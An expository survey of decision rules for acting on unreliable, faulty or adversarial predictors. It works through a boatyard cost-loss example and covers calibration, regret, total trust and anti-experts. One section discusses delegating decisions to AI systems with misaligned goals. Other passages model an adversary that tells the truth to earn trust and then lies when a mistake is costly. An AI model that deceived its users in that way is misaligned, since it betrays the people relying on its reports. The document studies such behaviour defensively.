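# Acting on unreliable predictions: decision rules for mistaken, faulty and adversarial predictors

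## Predictions, decisions and the ways a predictor can fail

People often have to act on predictions before they can find out whether they are correct. A farmer relies on a weather forecast, for example, and a hospital manager on an estimate of next month's admissions. A predictor here is any source, human or machine, whose predictions a decision-maker uses. Researchers look for decision rules that do acceptably well even when the predictor is wrong, broken or hostile, and for the assumptions under which they do so. They draw on decision theory, game theory, statistics and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of belief and evidence), and many of their practical tools come from meteorology.

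### The storm problem

A decision problem consists of possible states of the world, available actions, and a utility for each pairing of the two. The decision-maker does not see the state. In the version in Simeone (2026), *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, the decision-maker sees only an observation that carries some information about the state. Here, the observation is a prediction. The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by each state's probability. The best response to a prediction is the action with the highest expected utility, assuming the prediction is true.

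Suppose a boatyard owner can pay 20 each morning to protect the boats. If the boats are unprotected and a storm comes, the damage is 100.

| | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | 20 | 20 |
| Do not protect | 100 | 0 |

If the predicted chance of a storm is p, leaving the boats out has an expected cost of 100p, while protecting them costs 20 either way, so it is best to protect them whenever p exceeds 0.2. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss problem. In general, the threshold is the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents.

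Suppose storms come on one day in ten. An owner who never protects pays 10 a day on average, and one who always protects pays 20. With perfect forecasts, the owner would protect only on storm days and pay 2. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, uses the same reference points. Without a forecast, the cost is that of always protecting or never protecting, whichever is cheaper. With a perfect forecast, it is the cost of protecting only when the event occurs.

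An owner who simply believes the predictor treats any probability above 0.2 as a warning, however far above 0.2 it is. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, describes a warning system by its hit rate H, the share of storm days that had a warning, and its false alarm rate F, the share of calm days that had one. At the boatyard's prices, his formula gives an average daily cost of 10 − 8H + 18F. F has the larger coefficient because calm days are nine times as common as storm days. Following the warnings is cheaper than never protecting only if the hit rate is more than 2.25 times the false alarm rate.

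Regret is how much more a rule costs than a stated benchmark. Suppose the owner protects on ten days of a thirty-day month, including two of the three days with storms, at a total cost of 300. Perfect foresight would have cost 60, so regret against that benchmark is 240. Never protecting would also have cost 300, so regret against never protecting is zero.

A minimax rule picks the action whose worst case, over a stated set of possibilities, is least bad. If the owner allows that anything may happen, protecting the boats costs at most 20 and leaving them out costs at most 100, so the minimax choice is to protect them every day. If the owner knows that the chance of a storm never exceeds 15%, the worst expected cost of leaving the boats out falls to 15, and the minimax choice is to leave them out. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues,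 2025) treats best response and full minimax caution as two extremes. Best response means acting as though the forecast were correct, and full minimax caution means acting as though it carried no information.

Calibration is a property of the predictor, not of the decision rule. A predictor is calibrated if a storm comes on 30% of the days when it gives a probability of 30%, and the same holds for every other probability it gives. Calibrated predictions are right on average, but they aren't necessarily useful. At the boatyard, where storms come on 10% of days, a predictor that gave 10% every day would be perfectly calibrated, but the owner would learn only the long-run rate from it. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) gives an example from a town where it rains half the time. One predictor always gives 50%. Another correctly gives 0% or 100% on ninety-nine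 days in a hundred, and on the remaining days it gives 49% when the true rate is 51%, or the reverse. The second predictor is miscalibrated, but everyone who acts on it does at least as well as they would with the first, whatever decision they face.

### Three kinds of failure

A mistaken predictor faithfully reports its estimate, but the estimate is wrong. Suppose that a fifth of the days at the boatyard are unsettled and bring storms 40% of the time, while the rest bring storms 2.5% of the time. The predictor can tell the two kinds of day apart, but it estimates the risk on unsettled days at 15%. An owner who relies on it never protects, and pays 10 a day on average. An owner who knew the true rates would protect on unsettled days and pay 6. If the predictor had put the risk on unsettled days at 25%, it would still have been badly wrong, but the error would have cost nothing because the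 owner should protect at either 25% or 40%.

Trusting an honest forecast can leave someone worse off than having no forecast. Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, asked what influenza forecasts from a US forecasting challenge would have been worth to an official deciding whether to prepare for a severe season. Their score is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that is only as useful as the historical frequency of severe seasons. Averaged over cost-loss ratios from 0.05 to 0.95, the best of seven models scored 0.47, the worst scored −2.60, and five scored below zero. At the boatyard's prices, an official following the best model would have prepared in two of seven seasons, at a total cost of 40. An official who relied on the historical rate of 32% would have prepared every year and paid 140. The sample is very small,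 with only one severe season in the seven, so one more could change how the models rank.

A faulty predictor is one whose output does not reflect its evidence. The mildest case is noise. If warnings appear at random on half of all days, a warning is as likely before a calm day as before a storm, and an owner who believes them pays 15 a day, more than an owner who never protects. A sensor may also stick at one value, or someone may have wired it backwards, so that it gives 0% before every storm and 100% before every calm day. The owner then protects on exactly the wrong days and pays 28 a day on average, the most that any pattern of warnings could cost.

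An adversarial predictor chooses its output to harm the decision-maker. If the owner believes every prediction, the predictor does the most harm by copying the backwards sensor.

| What the owner believes | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Forecast stuck at 0% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Random warnings on half of days | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 |
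| Forecast stuck at 100% | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Reversed forecast, by fault or by malice | 0 | 1 | 28 |

On any given day, an adversary and a miswired sensor can produce the same output. A backwards sensor stays backwards after the owner notices, but an adversary that sees the owner reversing its forecasts can start telling the truth, which brings the bill back to 28. The harm an adversary can do is limited because it controls the forecasts but not the weather. An owner who knows the long-run rate of storms can ignore the predictor, never protect, and pay 10 a day whatever the forecast.

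### Why a reliable liar is harmless

Trusting the backwards sensor leads to the highest cost in the table. If the owner knows about the wiring, however, the sensor is as good as a perfect forecast, because doing the opposite of what it recommends costs 2 a day.

Less extreme sources work the same way. Take a source that answers yes or no and is right nine times in ten, on storm days and calm days alike. After a "yes", Bayes' rule raises the chance of a storm from 10% to 50%, so the owner should protect. If the source is instead wrong nine times in ten, a "no" raises the chance to 50%. The two sources carry the same information. A source that is right half the time carries none, and leaves the chance at 10% whatever it reports.

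Now suppose the owner knows the source is one of the two informative kinds but not which, and gives each even odds. A "yes" is then equally likely before a storm and before a calm day, so the chance of a storm stays at 10%. A single report therefore has no value to the owner, although one from either kind of source would have been valuable if the owner could have identified which kind it was.

The philosophers Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, call a source unreliable if it does not track the truth particularly well and anti-reliable if it tends to get things wrong, though the ordinary word "unreliable" covers both. They argue that the two call for extremely different responses. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares two formal models of testimony that differ on this point. In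 Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model, an unreliable witness might as well be flipping a coin, so the right response is to ignore the report. In Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model, a witness can be so bad that the report counts as evidence for the opposite, as when a used-car dealer praises one vehicle over another.

Reversing a forecast that is always wrong gives the right answer only when there are two possible answers. If the forecast is a choice among calm, gale and hurricane, knowing that it is always wrong rules out the one forecast and leaves the other two possible. To choose between them, the owner needs to know which outcome each wrong forecast corresponds to.

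A record of past forecasts can often supply that map. The mistaken predictor of the last section is easy to repair, since an owner who keeps notes will find that "15%" means 40% and can act on the corrected figure. Weather forecasters say a system has reliability when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and resolution when it can sort days into groups with different outcomes. The guide *Forecast verification* points out that a system can have resolution even if its forecasts are wrong. *Separating the signal from the noise* (Bonavita and Geer, 2026) explains that calibration after the fact can often improve reliability but cannot improve resolution. Zhu and Ebert go further and hold that statistical correction can in principle always enforce reliability. That is true of a predictor whose errors keep the same pattern, but correction offers little against one that can change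 its pattern once the correction is in place.

### Predictions about the decision-maker

Protecting the boats changes the damage from a storm but not the chance of one, and the calculation behind the 0.2 threshold relies on this. Simeone explicitly assumes that the agent cannot modify the environment that generates the states and observations.

Some predictors forecast the decision-maker's own choice instead. For example, an insurer might predict each night whether the owner will protect the boats in the morning, and grant a discount of 50 if it expects that the owner will. The discount is settled by morning, so protecting cannot cause it, but if the insurer predicts well, nearly all owners who protect will have received it. An expected utility calculation needs a probability for the discount. It could use the probability given that the owner protects, or one that stays the same whatever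 the owner chooses. Decision theorists have argued for decades over which is right, mostly through Newcomb's problem, a puzzle with the same structure. Another complication is that an owner who hears the prediction before choosing can make it false.

### What "sound" has to mean

Calling a decision rule "sound", meaning safe to follow whatever the predictor is like, is meaningless until we specify which predictors the claim covers and which benchmark measures the harm. For example, reversing every forecast works very well if the class contains only sensors with reversed readings, but is disastrous if it includes an accurate forecaster.

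The measured harm depends just as much on the benchmark. Feng and colleagues discuss two published measures of the harm from believing a bad predictor. U-calibration compares the believer with someone who responds to the best single fixed forecast. Calibration decision loss compares the believer with someone who knows the true frequency behind each number the predictor gives. Both measures take the worst case over many decision problems, but the comparisons are easy to make for the boatyard alone. Believing the backwards sensor costs 28 a day. Responding to the fixed forecast of 10% would have cost 10, so the harm is 18 by the first comparison. Someone who knew the true frequency behind each of the sensor's numbers would have paid 2, so the harm is 26 by the second.

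Changing the benchmark can also change the recommended action. Suppose the owner knows only that today's chance of a storm lies between 5% and 25%. The worst expected cost is 25 without protection and 20 with it, so an owner following a minimax rule for cost protects the boats. Regret is the extra expected cost compared with the better action. It can reach 15 if the owner protects the boats and the true chance is 5%, but at most 5 if the owner leaves them out and the chance is 25%. An owner following a minimax rule for regret therefore leaves them out. Stephenson found a similar split in simulated months of daily warnings. Average losses were lowest with a false alarm rate of 0.08, but an owner who mainly feared a very bad month did best with more frequent warnings, at a false alarm rate of 0.23.

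A guarantee can hold even for a hostile predictor if the benchmark is modest enough. Nobody can usually certify an individual probability, because each day happens only once, so *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (Zhao and Ermon, 2021) proposes that the predictor back its numbers with bets. If it predicts a 10% chance of a storm and the owner leaves the boats out, the owner pays it 10 if the day stays calm and receives 90 if a storm comes. The bet is fair at the predictor's stated probability, and the owner's total cost, including any storm damage, is 10 either way. The guarantee holds for any predictor that pays its debts. However, the benchmark is only the cost implied by the forecast, and a better forecast might have implied a lower one.

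The main criteria in the literature each fix the class of predictors and the benchmark differently:

- Trust conditions, such as total trust, concern the decision-maker's own opinion of the predictor, and mark out when to let its probabilities replace one's own.
- Calibration puts observed frequencies in the place of that opinion, and makes best response the best policy among those that use only the prediction.
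- Tests use a record of forecasts and outcomes to tell an informed predictor from an impostor, which Olszewski and Peski, in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, describe as difficult and often impossible.
- Regret bounds assume nothing about the advisers and limit how far a rule can fall behind the best of them in hindsight.
- Consistency and robustness describe how a rule fares with one untrusted prediction, first if it is right and then if it is arbitrary.
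- Honest-majority conditions allow a user to combine several predictors safely as long as few enough of them are corrupt.
- Incentive conditions apply to predictors that care what the decision-maker does, and aim to make honest forecasting pay.
- Causal, evidential and functional decision theory give competing accounts of the right choice when the predictor has forecast that very choice.
- Worst-case rules allow the widest class of predictors, and some predictors in that class defeat every rule.

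## Trust: when to let a predictor's probabilities decide

A user who cannot inspect a predictor can still treat its reports as evidence. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) traces this approach to a 1974 paper by Morris, who compared consulting an expert to performing an experiment. The expert's probability sums up what the expert knows, but the user treats it as data. To judge whether a storm is coming, the user estimates how likely the predictor would be to give this report if a storm were coming, and how likely if it weren't. The user then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds of a storm by the ratio of the first likelihood to the second.

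### Weighing a report from a doubtful source

Suppose a storm and a calm day are equally likely, and a source answers yes or no when asked whether a storm is coming. An honest source is right 90% of the time and an adversarial one 10% of the time. If the user thinks there is a 30% chance that this source is adversarial, the probability that its answer is right is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. A "yes" therefore raises the user's probability of a storm from 50% to 66%.

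If the chance of an adversary is q, the report is right with probability 0.9 − 0.8q. When q is 0.5, as it was for the boatyard owner, this probability is 50% and the report is no evidence either way. When q is above 0.5, the report is wrong more often than right, so a "yes" is evidence of a calm day.

| Chance that the source is adversarial | Chance of a storm after "yes", if it was 50% before | Chance of a storm after "yes", if it was 10% before |
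|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 50% |
| 30% | 66% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 34% | 5% |
| 100% | 10% | 1% |

The last column applies to the boatyard, where the threshold for protecting the boats is a 20% chance of a storm. With a 30% chance of an adversary, the chance of a storm is only 18% even after a "yes", so the owner should leave the boats out after either report. The report affects the decision only if the chance of an adversary is below 26%, when the owner should protect the boats after a "yes", or above 74%, when the owner should protect them after a "no".

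A report is also evidence about whether the source is honest. Because storms are rare at the boatyard, an honest source would warn on 18% of days and an adversarial one on 82%. A warning therefore raises the chance that the source is adversarial from 30% to 66%, before anyone has seen the weather.

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, study this kind of suspicion in general. Their user gives weight τ to the source's stated behaviour and 1 − τ to some alternative, and updates on the weighted average of the two likelihoods. The rarity of a message affects the update unless trust is complete (τ = 1), in which case only the ratio of likelihoods matters.

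Their example is a text message asking for money. A family member sends one with probability 2/3 if in need and 1/3 if not. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. Both ratios are two to one, so if the prior odds are even, a fully trusting reader becomes 67% confident that the need is real in either case. If there is a 1% chance that the sender is a scammer, who always asks for money, the family member's message still raises the chance of need to 66%, but the acquaintance's raises it only to 50.2%.

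A report can also lower belief in what it asserts. For two states, *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* shows that this happens when the alternative behaviour's support for the opposite conclusion, weighted by 1 − τ, exceeds the stated behaviour's support for the asserted one, weighted by τ. In the storm example, the honest and adversarial sources support opposite conclusions equally strongly, so the turning point is τ = 1/2.

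### Why users cannot always adopt the predictor's probabilities

Working out a likelihood for every possible report takes a lot of judgement, so philosophers have looked for conditions under which a user can skip that step and act on the predictor's own probabilities. The best-known condition is reflection, under which the user adopts the predictor's probabilities on learning them. Some versions apply to one probability at a time and others to the predictor's whole set of probabilities. Gallow's *Local and Global Deference* proves that the two kinds are equivalent except for one peculiar family of experts, and concludes that philosophers can ignore the difference.

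Reflection rules out deferring to any predictor that might doubt its own reliability. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call an expert with such doubts modest. Suppose a user wants to defer to whichever of two forecasters, Ana and Ben, is better informed. If it is Ana, she is 70% confident that she is. If it is Ben, he gives a 40% chance that Ana is. Now the user learns that the better-informed forecaster's opinions are Ana's, and so can be certain that Ana is better informed. Ana is only 70% sure of this, so the user cannot adopt all of her opinions.

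Under New Reflection, a common repair, the user adopts the opinions the expert would have after learning that they are the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this condition is too weak. Suppose there are two forecasters, and whichever is better informed gives an 80% chance that the other one is. A user who starts at 50% can satisfy New Reflection, because each forecaster would correct the mistake on learning which of them is better informed. But if the user let the better-informed forecaster choose a side in an even bet on that question, the user would lose every time. Dorst and colleagues call such a forecaster an anti-expert. A good condition for trust should exclude anti-experts, which resemble the backwards sensor at the boatyard.

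### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues propose a test based on decisions. Suppose the user can either pick an option now or commit to whichever option has the highest expected utility under the expert's probabilities and the user's own utilities. The user values the expert if, in every possible decision problem, the user expects this commitment to yield at least as much utility as any option they could pick now.

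They prove that this is equivalent to total trust. On learning that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least t, the user's own estimate must also be at least t. This has to hold for every quantity X and every threshold t:

E_user[X | E_expert(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

Total trust allows for modesty because it sets only a lower limit. If the user learns that the better-informed forecaster is at least 70% confident in Ana, total trust requires the user to be at least 70% confident too, so the user may become certain of Ana.

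One half of the proof shows that whenever trust fails, there is a decision the user would not delegate. Suppose that when the expert values a gamble at 10 or more, the user expects it to pay only 8, and that the alternative is a fixed payment just under 10. The expert takes the gamble only when it values the gamble at 10 or more, which is when the user would prefer the fixed payment. Otherwise the expert takes the payment anyway. The user would therefore do better to take the payment every time.

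The other half starts from a decision that the user would rather make than leave to the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that there must then be some option and some positive t such that the expert expects that option to beat its own choices by at least t only when it is already choosing that option. On those occasions the actual difference is zero, which is less than t, so total trust fails.

Before letting the expert decide, the user must trust its estimates of payoffs as well as its probabilities for events, including conditional ones. In one of their examples, the user trusts every one of the expert's probabilities in the one-sided sense. The user gives three states probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a bet pays 29, −3 or −13 in those states, so the user expects to lose 0.26 on it. Whatever the true state, the expert expects to gain at least 0.3 and would accept the bet. The user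 would therefore not let the expert decide on it.

A user totally trusts an expert exactly when they expect the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as their own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari, 2023) proves this directly for all quantities at once, using a measure that penalises opinions for the losing bets they would lead someone to accept and the winning bets they would lead someone to reject.

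A good result on a single measure does not justify the same trust. Dorst and colleagues describe a user who expects an expert to do better on the Brier score (the squared gap between a probability and the outcome) for every event. Yet when the expert gives one event a probability of 90%, the user gives it only 80%.

### An overconfident forecaster worth following

Total trust on a single question can hold even if the user disagrees with some of the forecaster's numbers. Suppose someone planning outdoor events expects the following from a weather forecaster over 100 days:

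| Forecast chance of rain | Days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 75% | 20 | 14 |
| 25% | 50 | 15 |
| 0% | 20 | 0 |

The forecaster is overconfident. The planner's probability of rain is 70% after a 75% forecast and 30% after a 25% forecast, so reflection fails. But it rains on 24 of the 30 days with a forecast of at least 75% (80%), and on 15 of the 70 days with a forecast of 25% or less (21%). The forecaster also passes at the other thresholds, so the planner totally trusts it about rain.

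Now suppose that hiring a tent costs 72 and rain without a tent costs 100. Without a forecast, the planner estimates a 39% chance of rain every day, and so would never hire a tent and would lose 3,900 over the 100 days. If the planner follows the forecaster, they hire a tent on 30 days and spend 3,660 in total, including rain damage on the other days. If the planner instead treats a 75% forecast as a 70% chance of rain, they hire a tent only when the forecast is 100% and spend slightly less, 3,620. Whatever the tent's price, following the forecaster never costs more than acting on the planner's original estimate.

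Dorst and colleagues give a similar example in which the user adopts a probability of 50% when the expert's is 60%. The expert has no doubts about its own opinions, so modesty doesn't explain the difference. For such an expert, total trust on every question is equivalent to reflection, but total trust on one question is weaker than reflection.

Total trust is still fragile if the predictor might be hostile. If the source in the storm example gives probabilities of 90% or 10% instead of "yes" or "no", storms are again as likely as calm days, and there is a 30% chance that the source is an adversary, then a report of 90% implies only a 66% chance of a storm, so total trust fails. Following the source may still be worthwhile, depending on the cost of protection. If protection costs 50 and prevents a loss of 100, following the source costs 42 a day on average, while ignoring it costs 50. If protection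 costs 80, following the source costs 57, which is worse than the 50 it costs to never protect.

Even a 1% chance that the predictor is an adversary rules out total trust here, because the user should then treat a prediction of 90% as 89.2%. If protection costs between 89.2 and 90, the user would rather decide alone. Deciding alone gains the user very little at most, but total trust has to hold for every decision.

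### When the predictor has different goals

So far, the expert's probabilities have served the user's own goals. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when people should delegate decisions to AI systems whose goals may differ from theirs.

Herrmann and colleagues prove that a user should be willing to delegate every decision to an agent only under a very strict condition. Suppose the user learned exactly what the agent believes and wants. Whenever the user would then prefer one act to another, the agent must prefer it too. And whenever the agent thinks one event is more probable than another, the user must be at least as confident in the first as in the second. The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, is certain of its own beliefs and goals, and has a rich enough range of acts to choose from. The researchers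 acknowledge that real AI systems may not fit this model, but expect delegation to be harder when the systems don't.

Delegating only some decisions requires much less trust. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and the agent will say either 60% or 40%. The user considers the agent extremely underconfident, believing that it always rains when the agent says 60% and never rains when it says 40%. The user should let the agent handle any simple bet on rain, whatever the price. They may still disagree about a bet after the agent gives its forecast. If the bet costs 0.90 and pays 1 if it rains, an agent that says 60% will reject it, but the user, on hearing 60%, would want to accept.

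Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a user who knows roughly which decisions will come up should compare the expected loss from the agent's mistakes with the expected loss from the user's own. Decision calibration applies a similar idea to forecasts, requiring them to be right only in the ways that matter for a given set of decisions.

In one of their examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and Alice can open it or take nothing. On her own she always opens it, and gains 2 on average. Bob has better information, because he can first rule out one of the values that isn't in the box. But his goals differ from hers, so he either overvalues opening the box by 4 or undervalues it by 3, with equal probability. If Bob decides, Alice gains an average of 1.92 over the twelve equally likely cases, so she should keep the decision. If Bob shared her goals, she would gain 2.33 on average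 and should delegate.

An agent may also have options that the user lacks. Herrmann and colleagues point out that delegating could then make sense even if the agent is trying to minimise the user's payoff, as long as the agent's worst option for the user is better than the user's own best option. But having more options may also let the agent do more damage.

### Learning whether to trust an expert

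A user who doesn't know how reliable an expert is can try to find out from experience. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) simulates this using bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs. The learners faced 20 actions and 500 possible worlds, and saw an expert's outcomes but not the actions that produced them. The expert chose the best action half the time and a random action the other half. At each step, a learner could update on either its own outcome or the expert's.

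One learner assumed that the expert always chose the best action. In worlds where the best action had a distinctive outcome, this learner suffered high, sustained regret against the best action because it treated the results of the expert's random actions as though they came from the best one. Another learner estimated the expert's behaviour while it learned about the payoffs. It worked out that the expert was unreliable, relied on its own outcomes instead, and avoided the sustained regret. In other worlds, the best action's outcomes looked the same whichever action was best, so watching the expert could not help. Both learners ignored the expert in those worlds and did about equally well.

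The expert in that comparison was erratic. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also analyse an adversarial expert, which mixes genuine outcomes with ones chosen to make a naive learner believe in the wrong world. If few enough outcomes are misleading, the learner still discovers the truth, but more slowly. Above a threshold that depends on the problem, the learner becomes confident in the wrong world, and more data makes it more confident. Their method for modelling the expert offers limited protection here because it assumes that the expert's behaviour stays the same over time and that the expert cannot make up outcomes.

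### What if the prior is wrong, or the adversary knows it?

All of these methods need some prior view of how the source might fail, but Valsecchi notes that there may be no record of past predictions to base it on. An expert may also share the user's information or repeat the user's opinion, so that agreement looks like independent support when it isn't.

Some models exclude hostile sources by assumption. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, for example, considers only sources that do better than chance. In the storm example, this would mean assuming that the chance of an adversary is below one half, but the user needs to know whether that is true before deciding how to read a report.

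If the user is certain of a false assumption, no amount of data will correct it. An exercise in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) involves a news source that receives endless signals about whether the truth is A or B. Each signal is right three times in four. The source always passes on signals for A, but reports some of the signals for B as A. The reader is certain that it misreports half of the B signals, and so expects 87.5% of reports to favour A if A is true, and 62.5% if B is true. Suppose B is true, but the source misreports more than about 69% of the B signals. More than about 77% of reports then favour A. This fits what the reader expects if A is true better than what they expect if B is true, so they eventually become certain of A.

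An adversary who knows the user's prior can exploit it. Suppose the user in the storm example thinks there is a 70% chance that the source is an adversary, assumes an adversary would lie nine times in ten, and so does the opposite of whatever the source recommends. The user expects to be right 66% of the time. But an adversary can defeat this strategy by always telling the truth, as in the boatyard example. The user is then right only when the source is honest but mistaken, which is 3% of the time.

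Following the source's reports is safer than reversing them if the chance of an adversary is low enough. If that chance is 30%, a user who follows every report will be right at least 63% of the time, even if the adversary always lies. This minimum stays above 50% as long as the chance of an adversary is below about 44%, while reversing the reports gives no such guarantee.

Checking reports against the weather doesn't solve the problem either. If the user starts with a 30% chance of an adversary, and assumes an adversary would lie nine times in ten, a single correct report reduces that chance to 4.5%. Three correct reports reduce it to less than 0.1%. An adversary could therefore tell the truth three times and save its lie for a day when a mistake would cause a large loss. Valsecchi describes a model by Sobel in which an adviser may be a friend or an enemy, and repeated dealings give the adviser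 a reason to build a reputation for honesty. The standard Bayesian treatment leaves this out because it models the expert as a mechanism that generates data, not as someone planning ahead.

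## Calibration: what honest frequencies allow a user to conclude

The trust conditions in the last section depend on the user's opinion of the predictor. Calibration is a claim about frequencies, and a user who knows that it holds doesn't need an opinion about the predictor's motives or methods.

### Why best response wins

Suppose the boatyard owner sees only the forecasts of a fully calibrated predictor and groups the days by forecast. A rule that uses only the forecasts has to treat all the days in a group alike. In the 30% group, storms come on 30% of days, so leaving the boats out costs 30 a day on average and protecting them costs 20. The owner would calculate the same costs by taking the forecast at face value. This is true in every group, so choosing the action that looks cheaper each day gives the lowest average cost of any rule that uses only the forecasts. Simeone gives a short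 general proof. It doesn't depend on the prices of protection and damage, so one calibrated predictor works for every user who wants the best average result, whatever their utilities. Each user also knows in advance what their decisions will cost on average.

The converse also holds. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a predictor is calibrated exactly when best response leaves no user with swap regret in any decision problem. Swap regret is the amount a user could have saved by replacing one action with another throughout, for example by protecting the boats on every day when they had left them out. A miscalibrated predictor therefore harms some possible user, though not necessarily the one at hand.

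### What calibration does not promise

The best rule that uses only the forecasts may still be a poor one. At the boatyard, the constant forecast of 10% is calibrated, but best response to it costs 10 a day. With a calibrated predictor that forecasts 40% on unsettled days and 2.5% on the rest, best response costs 6 a day.

Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2022) therefore recommends judging forecasters by the Brier score, the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. Refinement captures a forecaster's resolution, and lower scores are better. The constant forecast scores 0 for calibration and 0.09 for refinement. The mistaken predictor from the first section, which said 15% on unsettled days, scores 0.0125 and 0.0675. Its total is better, 0.08 against 0.09, although trusting either predictor costs 10 a day. The owner can correct the mistaken predictor's numbers, but no correction can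 improve the constant forecast. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) points out that a forecaster can be calibrated by randomising, with no knowledge of the weather.

Calibration also does not make any single forecast correct. On an unsettled day, the constant forecast is 30 percentage points too low, and the owner cannot tell.

The proof also assumes that utility is linear in whatever the predictor forecasts. This always holds when the forecast is a full set of probabilities and the user cares about the average result, but it can fail when the forecast is a single expected quantity. Suppose only waves above 1.5 metres damage boats. A calibrated forecast of 1 metre fits days when the waves are always 1 metre high, and also days when they are 2 metres half the time and flat otherwise, but boats can be damaged only on the second kind of day. According to *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for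 Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025), known results on calibration rely on linearity, and restoring it by forecasting more features of the outcome can take exponentially many features, or infinitely many.

### A forecast that is right only on average

At a stormier boatyard with the same prices, storms come on one day in five. The predictor forecasts a 10% chance of a storm on half the days and 30% on the other half, but the true chance is 30% when it forecasts 10%, and 10% when it forecasts 30%. Its average forecast is still 20%, which matches the overall storm rate.

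| What the owner does | Cost when the forecast is 10% (true chance 30%) | Cost when the forecast is 30% (true chance 10%) | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the forecast | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| Always protects | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Never protects | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Acts on correct forecasts | 20 | 10 | 15 |

An owner who trusts the predictor expects to pay 15 a day and actually pays 25. Ignoring it costs 20.

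If the owner knows only that the average is right, the true chances on the two kinds of day could be any pair that averages 20%. Trusting the forecasts could then cost up to 30 a day, if storms came on 40% of the "10%" days and never on the others. Always protecting and never protecting both cost 20 a day in every case. No rule can guarantee less than 20, because if the true chance is 20% every day, protecting and not protecting each cost 20. An owner who wants the best guarantee should therefore ignore the forecasts.

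### Acting on a partial promise

Kiyani and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general method. They describe a calibration promise by a list of test functions. Each test function h gives a weight to every possible forecast, and the promise is that the weighted errors average out to zero:

E[h(forecast) × (outcome − forecast)] = 0

A test that gives every forecast the same weight checks only that the overall average is right. Full calibration means passing every possible test. Each test a predictor passes rules out some of the ways the world might be, and leaves the user with those consistent with the results. In the reversed example, the predictor would fail a test that weights each error by the forecast itself, because the weighted errors average −0.02. If a predictor gives only two forecast values, passing both this test and the equal-weight test means the forecasts are correct. A predictor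 that gives more values would need to pass more tests.

The minimax rule maximises expected utility in the worst reality left in the set. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the user can find it by replacing each forecast v with a shifted forecast q*(v) and responding to that. The shifted forecast is the value of p that minimises

val(p) + p × [λ₁h₁(v) + … + λₖhₖ(v)]

Here val(p) is the utility of the best action when the true chance is p. The multipliers λ keep the worst case consistent with the promise, and the user can compute them by standard optimisation. Without the second term, the minimum would occur at the chance that is worst for the user, whatever the forecast.

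Forecasts help a user by separating days that call for different actions, so the worst case the tests allow is the one in which they separate those days least. In the reversed example, q* is 20% for both forecasts. The two actions tie at 20%, but the owner gets the guarantee only by choosing the same action for both forecasts.

A common form of partial calibration divides the forecasts into bins and corrects the average in each. The shifted forecast is then the bin's average, and the user responds to that. The user ignores the forecast when there is only one bin, and the rule uses more of the forecasts' detail as bins are added. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) applies similar worst-case reasoning to several calibrated experts.

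### Decision calibration

The minimax rule becomes best response as soon as the list of tests includes one particular test for each action. This test requires the average forecast on the days when the forecast recommends that action to match the frequency of the outcome on those days. This condition, called decision calibration, comes from *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021). The reversed predictor fails it because its average forecast is 10% on the days when it recommends leaving the boats out, but storms come on 30% of those days.

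When forecasts are decision calibrated, no rule has a higher guaranteed minimum utility than best response. Decision calibration fixes the average outcome on the days assigned to each action, and utility is linear, so best response yields the same utility in every reality consistent with calibration. No other rule does better when the forecasts are entirely correct, which is one of those realities, so no other rule can have a higher minimum across all of them. Adding further tests doesn't change this result. If the tests hold only approximately, best response can fall short of the highest possible minimum by an amount that grows in proportion to the allowed error and the number of actions.

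The guarantee is weaker than the one from full calibration. Suppose half the days with forecasts below 20% have a forecast of 8% and a true chance of 24%, and the other half have a forecast of 16% and a true chance of 0%. The forecasts and the true chances both average 12%, so the predictor passes the owner's test for those days. The owner leaves the boats out and pays an average of 12 a day, as the forecasts imply. Someone who knew the true chances would protect the boats on the "8%" days and pay an average of only 10. But the owner can't learn the true chances from the guarantee, and a rule that works better here would do worse if the forecasts were correct.

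A neighbour who can protect the same kind of boat for 10 would do worse. The neighbour's threshold is 10%, so on these days the neighbour protects the boats only when the forecast is 16%, and pays 17 on average, when always protecting would have cost 10. A single predictor can satisfy both users, but it has to pass both sets of tests.

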